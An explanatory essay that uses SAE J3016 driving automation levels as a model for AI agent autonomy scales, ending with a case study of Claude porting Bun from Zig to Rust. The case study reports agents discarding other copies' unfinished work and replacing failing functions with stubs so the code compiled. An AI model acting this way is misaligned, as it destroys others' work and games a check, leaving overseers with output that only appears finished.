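# SAE driving automation levels as a model for AI agent autonomy scales

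## The six driving levels and how they were written

The reference document SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. These are the levels journalists refer to when they call a robotaxi "Level 4". SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts from the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the document in January 2014 and last revised it in April 2021. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has 41 pages, nearly half of them definitions.

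Proposals for software agent autonomy scales commonly cite J3016 as their model. A software agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. An agent booking a business trip might look up flights, check them against a calendar and buy the ticket. A scale for such agents has to specify which of these steps a person still performs or checks.

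### The levels

J3016 describes driving automation by who does which part of the dynamic driving task (DDT). The DDT is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, including steering, braking, and object and event detection and response (OEDR), which means noticing what happens on the road and reacting to it. It excludes trip decisions such as where and when to go.

The last two terms in the scheme are operational design domain (ODD) and fallback. A feature's ODD is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as road type, speed, weather and area. Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its ODD. Someone either takes over the driving task or brings the vehicle to a safe stop. A feature's level depends on the answers to five questions about these items.

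| Level | Name | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles fallback | Operating limits | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | A car with ordinary cruise control and automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
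| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes | Tesla Autopilot or Cadillac Super Cruise, as of 2021 |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Yes | A feature that drives in freeway traffic jams and hands back when traffic clears |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Yes | A Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | No | None yet; it would be a car that can go wherever a typical human driver can |

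Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a speed without responding to anything on the road. SAE counts only sustained work, which includes responding to events. Automatic emergency braking is also Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job.

Super Cruise is Level 2 even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained why in the SAE International interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The system does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong, so the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment. A camera aimed at the driver's face enforces this.

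The widest gap on the scale is therefore between Levels 2 and 3. SAE calls a Level 1 or 2 product a driver support feature because a driver supervises it and does the rest of the driving. From Level 3 upward, the product is an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while engaged. Wendling ruled out anything in between because a vehicle that does all the driving "except sometimes it screws up" still needs an attentive driver and so does not have an ADS.

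At Level 3 the person becomes a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must respond to a request to intervene, which is the system's alert to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to respond. The system must always be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in removing the operating limits. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) puts Waymo's cars at Level 4 and treats the step to Level 5 as very hard to achieve.

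### Five degrees from Germany and five levels from Washington

Scales of this kind are older than self-driving cars. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. It runs from a human doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone.

J3016 was modeled directly on a classification from BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, examined how automated driving would fare under German traffic and liability law. Traffic law places duties on a driver, so the group sorted systems by what the driver still had to do when a machine took over some of the driving.

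The resulting table, dated 6 September 2010, has five degrees of automation. In "driver only", the person steers, accelerates and brakes. In "assisted" driving, the system controls either the steering or the speed, and in "partial automation" it controls both while the driver monitors it at all times. In "high automation", the driver need not monitor the system but must take over within a certain lead time when prompted. In "full automation", if the driver does not respond to a prompt, the system can return to a minimal risk condition from every situation.

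For the last three degrees, the group invented a motorway assistant, a motorway chauffeur and a motorway pilot. All three use the same road and controls but differ in what the driver may stop doing.

The German table's example of "full" automation, the motorway pilot, is Level 4 in SAE's terms because it works only on motorways, up to a certain speed, and prompts the driver before it reaches its limits. The table has no degree for a car that can go anywhere.

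The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own levels, numbered 0 to 4, in a May 2013 policy statement. Its top level covered any vehicle that could drive a whole trip without expecting a person to take over. A shuttle confined to one campus and a car with no restrictions would both have been Level 4. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

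| SAE level | BASt degree (2010) | NHTSA level (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 No Driving Automation | Driver only | 0 No automation |
| 1 Driver Assistance | Assisted | 1 Function-specific automation |
| 2 Partial Driving Automation | Partial automation | 2 Combined function automation |
| 3 Conditional Driving Automation | High automation | 3 Limited self-driving automation |
| 4 High Driving Automation | Full automation | 4 Full self-driving automation |
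| 5 Full Driving Automation | None | 4 Full self-driving automation |

Section 8.14 of J3016 records that SAE's task force reviewed the German BASt report, talked to the institute and "largely adopted the BASt levels". The task force's principles included starting from existing work and changing only what was necessary.

SAE's main change was to add a sixth level for driving without operating limits. This shifted the names by one level, so German "high automation" became SAE's "conditional" and German "full automation" became SAE's "high", which can confuse readers who compare the two. SAE also wrote distinctions that lead step by step through the levels, and added explanations, examples and supporting definitions. It lists "minimal risk condition" among the additions, but the phrase was already in the German table and SAE added a formal definition. The international association of carmakers,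 OICA, later also adopted the German levels, aligned their English wording with J3016 and added its own sixth level.

### The first issue and three revisions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems* (2014) appeared on 16 January 2014. SAE International (2014) announced it during the week of the Detroit auto show as a common platform for engineers. The 12-page "Information Report" defined only the top three levels in detail and included the lower levels as reference points to show where its subject began.

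The first version described operating limits in terms of "driving modes". SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary sheet for that version, lists "some" driving modes for Levels 1 to 4 and "all" for Level 5. A driving mode was a type of scenario, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. But a feature may handle traffic jams only in daylight, in dry weather or on certain roads, and a list of scenarios leaves out those conditions. SAE dropped the term after the first version, calling it imprecise, and replaced it with the operational design domain.

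SAE International's revision of 30 September 2016 turned the report into a 30-page "Recommended Practice" and defined all six levels in detail. It also addressed the habit of assigning one level to a whole car. The 2014 scope statement had applied the definitions to vehicles, the systems inside them and their operation. The 2016 scope assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so the same car can be at Level 0 in town and Level 2 on the motorway. The 2014 summary sheet had already made this point in passing.

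The 2016 scope statement also excludes stability control, emergency braking and lane keeping assistance by name, because they intervene only for a moment. It defines a "role" as what the design expects of someone, regardless of what that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. The level number records this role allocation, which is the division of a task between person and system that the design expects.

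The third edition, published in June 2018, changed less. According to SAE International's 2018 rationale, it added several terms, corrected a few errors and made further clarifications. It also made a small but important change to the scope statement, replacing "driver" with "user" as the name for the human actor in driving. "Driver" was a poor name for someone who, at Level 3, does not drive until the system issues a request, and it suited a robotaxi passenger even less. The 2018 scope statement also includes fallback alongside the driving task when it assigns roles.

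SAE wrote the edition of 30 April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Their joint working group, formed in 2018, had representatives from nine countries, according to SAE. Wendling conceded that Americans had written most of the earlier text and left a fair amount of North American jargon in it. The group removed much of this jargon and clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. A system that can pull over by itself on most roads, but not on a bridge without a shoulder, stays at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a safe stop.

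The 2021 edition also added the name "driver support" for Levels 1 and 2 to the text of the standard. According to the Open Road Law Blog, this removed a confusion in earlier versions, which called Level 1 systems automated.

According to Wendling, the new terms for remote support were among the hardest parts of that round. Companies were building driverless vehicles for city districts, with staff in a distant control room, and the older editions had no agreed terms for what the staff did. The 2021 edition separates remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or information to a driverless vehicle that still does all the driving, from remote driving, in which the distant person performs driving work in real time. The two can look alike because the driver's seat is empty in both, but SAE does not count remote driving as automation.

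Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe this history as a widening of focus from technical vocabulary to human roles, and later to fleets and remote assistance centres. The last step fits the record well, but the step from vocabulary to human roles fits less well, because the German table was based entirely on human roles and a stated purpose of the 2014 summary sheet was already to clarify the driver's role at each level.

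J3016 is being revised again. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text as PAS 22736. A standards catalogue lists ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) as "to be revised", and gives 30 October 2025 as the completion date for that stage. The German standards institute DIN lists a successor project, begun on 8 August 2023 under the same ISO working group that helped to write the 2021 text. Its draft number includes "CD", for committee draft. The April 2021 edition remains current until that work ends.

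### What SAE wants the document to do

J3016's first guiding principle is that it should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". It names kinds of driving automation and sets no performance standard for any of them. In SAE's example, a feature that sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback is Level 3 rather than Level 4, but one can't conclude from this that it is unsafe or "non-compliant", because there is nothing in J3016 to comply with. Wendling called the scheme a convention that "could be other than it is", and defended it as comprehensive and coherent.

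SAE's stated purposes for the levels are broader than its modest description of them suggests. It wants them to clarify the driver's role, give engineers a framework for specifications, save time in conversation, and answer "questions of scope" for people who draft laws and regulations. A definition becomes normative when a legislature copies it into a statute, whatever SAE intended.

Under its guiding principles, J3016 should be useful in law, media and public discourse as well as in engineering. But Wendling described it as an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public", and said that "you sort of have to be a geek" to follow how the definitions fit together. For everyone else, SAE publishes a one-page chart of the levels, which it has redrawn more than once. The chart's designers never found a correct way to show object and event detection and response, the part of the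 driving task that separates Level 2 from Level 3.

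## Levels describe who does what, not how capable the system is

Five questions determine a J3016 level, and each answer either settles the level or leads to the next question. SAE International lists them in section 4 of the document, and they are paraphrased below in plain words.

| Question about the feature | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it either steer or control speed on a sustained basis? | Level 0 | Next question |
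| Does it do both at the same time? | Level 1 | Next question |
| Does it also do all the watching and responding (OEDR)? | Level 2 | Next question |
| Does it also handle fallback whenever the need arises? | Level 3 | Next question |
| Does it have operating limits (an ODD)? | Level 5 | Level 4 |

The answers depend on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, not on how well it drives. Even the question about operating limits is only about whether limits exist, so a feature confined to one car park and one that covers a whole city get the same answer.

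### Three features put through the questions

Some parking assistants steer while the driver works the pedals. They are Level 1 because they control steering but not speed. If they also worked the pedals, with the driver still supervising, they would be Level 2.

Super Cruise is a Level 2 feature, but people mistake it for a higher level because it steers and controls speed together, keeps its distance from the car ahead, and lets the driver's hands be off the wheel. Level 2 features detect and respond to some events but cannot recognize others, so the answer to the third question, which is about the complete job, is no. The editors who interviewed Barbara Wendling for SAE International made this mistake when they asked whether the driver is the "fallback-ready user" if Super Cruise meets something it can't handle. She had to explain that the term applies only at Level 3.

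With automated valet parking, the owner gets out near a garage and sends the car off to find a space. The car steers, brakes and watches for pedestrians, and since nobody is on board, it must also handle its own failures. It does all this itself, but only around designated parking facilities, so it is Level 4. That is two levels higher than a system that can steer along a freeway for hours.

### The rules that follow

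SAE assigns a level to the feature that is engaged, not to the car. In its example, one car has adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. When all of them are off, the owner drives at Level 0. Because the features engage one after another, the car has no single level, even if they share the same sensors and software. The exception is a vehicle built only for driverless operation, which has effectively the same level as its feature, so it is harmless to call one "a Level 4 robotaxi".

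The levels assign roles according to what the design expects, so someone who falls asleep with a Level 3 feature engaged is still the fallback-ready user. The Autopian's *PSA*, a column about carmakers' use of the levels, applies the same reasoning to a video of people asleep in a Tesla that is driving itself. The software is Level 2, so the sleeping driver is still driving and is to blame for a crash. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* states the rule plainly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A system's failures don't change its level either, so a feature designed for Level 5 is still Level 5 if it can't handle one particular road.

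The levels are also mutually exclusive. A traffic-jam feature cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4, because either it can always bring the car to a minimal risk condition or it sometimes relies on a person. For the same reason, SAE rules out fractions such as 2.5 or 4.7. A system that can pull over by itself almost anywhere, but not on a bridge, is a capable Level 3 feature. Calling it a "partial" Level 4 would make it unclear whether somebody has to be ready to take over.

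Finally, SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are only labels. This goes a little too far, because the levels are ordered by how much of the driving the system takes over. The questions are cumulative, so a Level 3 feature does everything a Level 2 feature does and also watches the road. SAE has a good case for its narrower explanation, which is only that the numbers don't rank merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2.

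### An easy Level 4 and a hard Level 3

Driverless airport shuttles have existed for decades and are Level 4. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, sheltered from the weather. SAE compares them with a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in mixed traffic, including in bad weather. The Level 3 feature needs far more technical capability, but it has the lower number because it can alert a person to take over.

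The mismatch comes from a deliberate choice by SAE. The document treats the system's role and the conditions in which it performs that role as independent, but "for simplicity" it "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels". Adaptive cruise control is therefore Level 1 whether it works only at high speed or at any speed. SAE addresses this by stating the level together with the operating limits, a pair it calls a usage specification, but the everyday shorthand "Level 4" omits the limits.

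*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) also notes that two Level 4 vehicles may differ in whether they can drive at night. A one-off research vehicle might handle a whole city at Level 4 with a safety concept that would never extend to wider use, and the paper proposes a separate scale for that kind of maturity.

### The dispute over "Level 2+"

Some carmakers and their suppliers advertise capability by adding plus signs to the level number. Mobileye, which makes driving technology for carmakers, uses "Level 2+". Mercedes-Benz calls its MB.Drive Assist Pro "Level 2++". Its partner NVIDIA uses the same label and says the work is "paving the path to Level 4".

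Wendling told SAE International that there is no Level 2-Plus, 3-Plus or 4-Plus. The person in the driver's seat is a driver, a fallback-ready user or a passenger, and a plus sign doesn't add another role. She blamed the term on marketing people who "play games with names", and warned that a company promising Level 3 for a feature that needs the driver's constant attention would face serious liability.

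Still, the plus sign reflects a real increase in what the car can do. Mercedes's earlier Drive Pilot was Level 3, but it worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes replaced it in the facelifted 2026 S-Class with the "Level 2++" system, which is designed for city streets across the US and can change lanes and navigate in heavy traffic. The new system can do more even though its level is lower. To reach Level 3, Mercedes would mainly need to add backup steering, braking and power so that the car could carry on safely after a failure. BMW has made a similar trade. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a BMW system that drives hands-off at up to 130 km/h and recognizes traffic lights, at a fraction of the cost of the company's former Level 3 product.

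The industry can therefore fairly complain that "Level 2" covers both a basic motorway assistant and a car that can cross a city. But adding a plus sign to the level is a bad way to express the difference, because the driver's job stays the same. heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* notes that the driver must be able to intervene at any time and always remains responsible. CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Launches Parking Lot to Destination Driver Assist in USA* (2026) describes the system as Level 2. The Autopian compares the system to a very bright six-year-old who still needs a babysitter. A buyer could easily take "2++" to mean "nearly 3" and conclude that the car needs less supervision, but a more capable Level 2 system needs just as much as a basic one.

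### Why people read the numbers as a ladder

Even specialists sometimes describe the levels as a ranking of capability. In a text meant to clear up confusion about the levels, Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2021) introduced them with "higher numbers indicating more capable driving automation technology". Another version of the same text, PAVE's *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, more carefully ties higher numbers to more control authority and notes that they are neither a linear progression nor necessarily safer. Consumer Reports makes a different mistake, giving whether a driver can take control as the only difference between Levels 4 and 5. In J3016 the difference is operating limits, and SAE describes a Level 5 car that its owner can drive whenever they like. The mistake is understandable if one assumes that each higher level further reduces the human's role.

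*It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, 2020) calls the levels misleading and argues that a scheme meant to give engineers some clarity now benefits technology developers far more than the public. J3016's wording is partly why people read the levels as a ladder. The section on its German origins describes "a step-wise progression through the levels", which fits poorly with the rule that the levels are nominal. The level names also encourage this reading, because "partial", "high" and "full" describe the machine and leave out the person.

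*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion piece by researchers who study automation in aviation and the military, goes further and objects to asking "who does what" at all, because doing so hides the question of how the person and the machine will work together. At Level 2, the driver gets whatever tasks the engineers couldn't automate, and nobody has checked whether a human can do the resulting job. This criticism is stronger than the complaint about ladders. It would still apply if everyone read J3016 correctly, since a level can record an allocation of work clearly even when the allocation is bad.

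SAE replies that the levels are a convention, and Wendling added that without this framework and its language people "couldn't even be having these arguments". That is a fair defense of the definitions, but it doesn't answer the objection to the numbers, because a convention could use labels that don't count upwards. The 2021 edition moves slightly in that direction by heading its definitions "Level or Category", but it keeps the digits. Critics haven't found an easy replacement. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the taxonomy. It reports a gap between J3016 and what its audience understands and needs, but concludes that proposing a clearly better scheme is "far from straightforward".

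### One software agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the same principle to software and names each level after the person's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. Some other scales instead grade agents by the range of tasks they can do.

To show that autonomy is a design choice, they hold one agent constant. It has a model that can operate a computer, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and a machine it shares with the user. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

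| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes reports and completes code as the user works | Plans and directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyzes data | Edits the plan and takes over any of the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for advice and preferences along the way | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
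| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login, a key or a sign-off | Approves, rejects or supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the activity logs and can shut the agent down |

The level numbers don't match SAE's. An SAE Level 3 system must hand over the driving as soon as the user asks, whereas a Level 3 user on this scale may have no way to take over directly and can only send the agent instructions.

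Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, an agent's capacity to act on an intention, which depends partly on its tools. In their example, an agent with access only to a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy because it runs in the background all day unsupervised. The airport shuttle is similar. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

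A lower level also doesn't guarantee less danger. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval poses similar risks to a Level 5 agent that can do it entirely on its own.

### Where the separation strains

Problems arise when an agent's level is measured. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which sets the level by the least help an agent needs from a user to pass a set of test tasks. In the first round the user gives no help, and an agent that reaches the pass mark counts as Level 5. If it fails, the user gives approvals, as at Level 4, then advice, as at Level 3, and so on until the agent passes.

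This comes close to measuring capability. The level can rise if the developer swaps in a stronger model without changing the rest of the design, or if the tasks get easier. An agent meant to consult its user could score Level 5 by showing that it can work without one. Feng and colleagues do acknowledge that capability influences autonomy, and the certificates they propose would cap an agent's level only for a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate.

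A weak model causes a more practical problem, because each user role also gives the agent duties. A Level 3 agent has to identify when to consult its user and what the user is likely to know. A Level 4 agent has to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues admit that this may be hard to do reliably. If the agent deletes a folder without flagging the deletion as consequential, the user never gets a request to approve it. As with the sleeping driver, the design still assigns the user a role, but the user no longer provides the protection that role was meant to ensure.

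So capability still limits which levels a developer can choose. A developer can make a capable agent ask permission for every step, but cannot make a weak one good at judging when to ask. The developer can instead narrow the agent's task. Feng and colleagues note that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, much as a simple control system can run a shuttle on a closed track. Their Level 4 example also lets the user list in advance which actions need approval, such as any login screen, so the agent only has to check its actions against that list.

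## Splitting the task into parts: driving and agent work

Before anyone can list the actions that need approval, they have to divide the agent's work into parts. SAE International does this for driving in its definition of the dynamic driving task, which names six subtasks. Each is operational (split-second control of the vehicle), tactical (maneuvering in traffic) or both. The examples below are for a car catching up with a slow truck on a motorway.

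| Subtask | Layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Operational | Keeping to the middle of the lane |
| Speeding up and slowing down | Operational | Easing off to keep a gap |
| Detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response | Both | Recognizing that the truck is slow and that another car is approaching in the next lane |
| Carrying out the response | Both | Holding back until that car has passed |
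| Planning maneuvers | Tactical | Deciding to overtake |
| Making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals or gestures | Tactical | Switching on the turn signal |

The third and fourth subtasks together are OEDR. Driver support features do a little of it. A lane-centering feature, for example, has to find the lane markings to steer. SAE calls this "limited" OEDR because it covers only what the feature needs for its own steering or speed control, and the driver does the rest. In one of SAE's examples, a driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key fob while a Level 2 feature parks it. If a dog walks into the car's path, the driver has to see it and release the button, which stops the car.

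SAE depicts driving as three nested loops. Operational control is the innermost, tactical work is the middle one, and trip decisions are the outermost. A Level 1 feature automates either steering or speed, which are both part of the innermost loop, and a Level 2 feature automates both. Features at Levels 3 to 5 automate the two inner loops completely, so all three levels cover the same driving work.

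The five questions that determine a level don't cover planning maneuvers or signaling. A Level 2 car that chooses when to change lanes, as Mercedes's does, already does tactical work. It stays at Level 2 because the driver still has to complete the OEDR, and because SAE's entries for each level are minimums.

### Michon's three layers

Task analyses of driving have listed as many as 1,700 subtasks, so researchers needed a way to group them. J3016 uses three kinds of effort, taken from a 1985 paper by the Dutch psychologist John Michon. Strategic effort is trip planning, which includes deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route. Tactical effort covers decisions during the trip, such as whether to overtake and how fast to drive. Operational effort consists of the small, almost automatic corrections that keep a car in its lane or steer it around a sudden obstacle.

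Three-layer models of driving existed before Michon's. According to Bellet, Bailly and colleagues (2007), Allen and colleagues divided driving into "microperformance", "situational performance" and "macroperformance" in 1970, partly by time scale.

The lower layers are less distinct than their names suggest. *Driver support systems and traffic safety* (Kuiken and Heijer, 1995) describes early models that treated steering as constantly correcting errors. These models proved too simple even for the operational layer. Drivers can't always correct an error immediately, so they also predict where the car will be and act on the prediction.

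SAE International leaves the strategic layer out of the driving task because it regards strategic decisions as the user's, even when navigation software makes some of them. In one of its Level 4 examples, a campus shuttle follows a route its dispatcher has specified. In another, the dispatcher specifies which roads a delivery vehicle may use in a business district but need not specify its route along them.

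Section 8.10 of J3016 applies the same reasoning to whole fleets. In a ride-hailing or delivery service, software may choose the timing, the route and even the destination. SAE still treats these as the user's decisions because the software serves purposes that the user has defined. The "user" here is the dispatcher, or the organization that puts the vehicles into service. For example, fleet software might send an empty robotaxi to wait near a stadium because a match is about to end. The software picks the stadium, but it does so because the company decided that its cars should go where passengers are likely to be.

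This makes sense in a taxonomy of driving, since a car drives the same way no matter who chose the destination. But it means a person can keep the strategic layer while making very few of its decisions.

### A counterpart for software agents

Tanida and Pöppel propose a similar hierarchy for driving, made up of a final goal, the milestones needed to reach it, and maneuvers such as passing another car. They suggest it can be adapted to other goal-directed activities. A simple test case is an agent that books a business trip.

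The agent's operational work consists of single actions, such as entering a date in a search form, editing a line of text or making a tool call (a structured request that other software carries out). Agent work doesn't divide into a pair of tasks like steering and speed control, so the step from Level 1 to Level 2 has no counterpart.

The next part is noticing events and responding to them. The airline's site may return an error, the fare may rise before checkout, or the calendar may show a second meeting in another city. The agent has to read each result, notice anything unexpected, and respond to it. It also has to notice its own mistakes, since SAE's account of OEDR includes events caused by the automation itself, such as undiagnosed errors. These may matter even more for an agent, because a mistake like booking a flight in the wrong month doesn't usually produce an error message.

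Planning the next steps corresponds to planning maneuvers. The agent decides whether to try another airport, or whether to check the calendar before reserving a fare. Signaling roughly corresponds to the messages an agent sends to tell people or other agents what it is about to change.

At the top level, the person who needs the ticket sets the goal by deciding whether, where and when to travel, much as a passenger gives a robotaxi an address.

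The layers are harder to separate in an agent than in a human driver. A driver plans the trip in advance and corrects the steering in a fraction of a second, but an AI model can produce an agent's plan and its next tool call in a single response. A low-layer action can also have large consequences, such as when one click buys a non-refundable ticket.

### Four stages that cut across the layers

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Unlike Sheridan's ten-level scale of 1978, this model lets a designer automate each stage to a different extent.

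All four stages fit inside OEDR. Detecting an object is acquisition, classifying it is analysis, preparing a response is decision, and executing the response is action. J3016 classifies OEDR only by whether the system performs all of it, but the separate stages are more useful for describing agents. An email assistant might read a whole inbox, identify the urgent messages and draft replies, but leave a person to send them. It is highly automated in the first two stages, partly automated in the third and hardly automated in the last.

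However, the stages don't show how large a decision is. Naming a file and choosing to rewrite an entire program are both decisions. Telling them apart requires Michon's layers, so a full description of an agent's work needs both the stage and the layer.

Human-factors researchers disagree about how well models like this describe real work. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, in which case the models' predictions fail to match what researchers see in practice. Wickens replies in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying and elaborating the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This dispute matters less when the stages serve only as a checklist of who did which part of a job.

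### Who did what in the Bun port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

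Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. However, his account is detailed and describes many of the failures. The project was very different from everyday agent use. Willison (2026) calls it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

| Part of the work | What Sumner did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal (strategic) | Decided to try a rewrite, to do it all at once and to keep Bun's design; later decided to merge it | Nothing |
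| Planning the next steps (tactical) | Set the order of the phases and the way each batch of work would run | Wrote the translation guide after discussing it with him; worked out where to move code that didn't fit the new structure |
| Noticing and responding (OEDR) | Read the outputs, spotted recurring problems and had the process changed | Worked through compiler errors and failed tests; reviewed every change |
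| Single actions (operational) | Ran the final program by hand and pressed the merge button | Wrote the code and saved it to the shared project |

Sumner saw two big questions, whether to translate everything at once and how to keep Bun the same program, and wrote that "everything else is tactics". Both questions concern the route, which Michon also puts in the strategic layer.

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. During the main translation, they wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, far too many for one person to read as they appeared. Two other copies reviewed each change, with instructions to assume the code was wrong.

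When the agents corrected compiler errors, all four stages ran without a person. The compiler, an ordinary program, produced a list of about 16,000 errors, and Claude analyzed them, chose the corrections and made them. In the layer above, Sumner read the outputs, worked out what was wrong and chose a remedy, which Claude carried out by editing its own instructions. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, as happened here when Sumner stopped correcting code by hand and instead corrected the process that generated it.

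One of those corrections came two minutes into the main run. Several copies of Claude were sharing a folder, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes there, including other copies' work. Sumner had the commands banned.

Of the SAE roles, Sumner's was closest to a Level 2 driver's, because he monitored the work for most of the 11 days and intervened when it went wrong. But a Level 2 driver can watch the whole road ahead, while Sumner could check only a sample of what the agents were doing.

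### When the destination moves

A car's destination stays fixed unless a passenger changes it. Traffic may change the route, but the car never has to work out what counts as arriving.

An agent given a loose goal, such as "improve the sign-up page", must decide whether to make the page faster, shorter or more persuasive, and each choice leads to different work. These are decisions about where to go, so they belong in Michon's strategic layer. But the agent makes them during the task, often using information that the user didn't have at the start, so the line between strategic and tactical work moves as the task proceeds.

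The Bun port had a clear overall goal, but the same thing happened on a smaller scale. When Sumner asked Claude to get all the crates, Rust's units of code, to compile, Claude replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the work. Sumner had meant compiling to be a step toward a working program, but the agents treated it as the goal. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

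Sumner's goal also changed during the work. He planned to spend a week testing whether Claude could do the job, and at first didn't expect it to succeed. A few days later he decided to merge the result. A person, rather than Claude, made this strategic decision in the middle of the task.

Driving has subgoals too, so the contrast shouldn't be drawn too sharply. SAE International allows a remote assistant to give a car revised goals during a trip, such as a new path around roadworks, and doesn't count this as choosing a destination. In Tanida and Pöppel's model, the connections between layers run in both directions, so trouble on the road could change the plan. But all these subgoals serve a destination set outside the driving task, and anyone can check whether the car has reached it.

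### A written specification as the destination

One answer is for the user to approve a written specification or plan before the work begins. The agent then has a fixed destination, and its remaining choices are tactical.

To prepare his specification, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then examined every field in Bun's data structures and proposed how long each piece of memory should stay in use. Other agents reviewed these proposals, which then went into a second document. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

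The port would be complete when it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version just as well as the Zig one. Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on every platform, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

The specification guided a very large job but left gaps. Sumner wanted Bun to behave as it had before, and the tests checked only part of that behavior. He counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team has since fixed them all. In one case, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into the limit.

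A port is also unusually easy to specify, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An agent designing a new product has no such reference. Its user can approve a plan but may not know which open questions matter until the agent reaches them.

The agent may also have drafted the plan, as Claude drafted the porting guide. Sumner knew Bun well enough to judge the guide, but a user who approves a plan without understanding it is more like the fleet company in SAE's example, which sets the purpose and leaves many strategic decisions to software.

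A specification therefore fixes the destination only for the questions it answers. When an agent reaches a question the specification doesn't answer, either someone extends the specification or the agent makes the choice itself. Sumner ran into this when he split Bun into about 100 crates, because many of them had circular dependencies that his preparation had not fully resolved. He had one group of agents work out where the code should go and write it down, then had another group move it, rather than starting over.

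## Operating limits, and Level 5, which has none

A specification sets out what an agent should achieve, but it doesn't have to cover where the agent may work or the conditions in which its developer expects it to work well. For driving, the operational design domain (ODD) covers both.

One example from SAE International is a driverless vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Written as logic, its ODD is:

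inside the ODD = (on the base) AND (daylight) AND (speed ≤ 25 mph)

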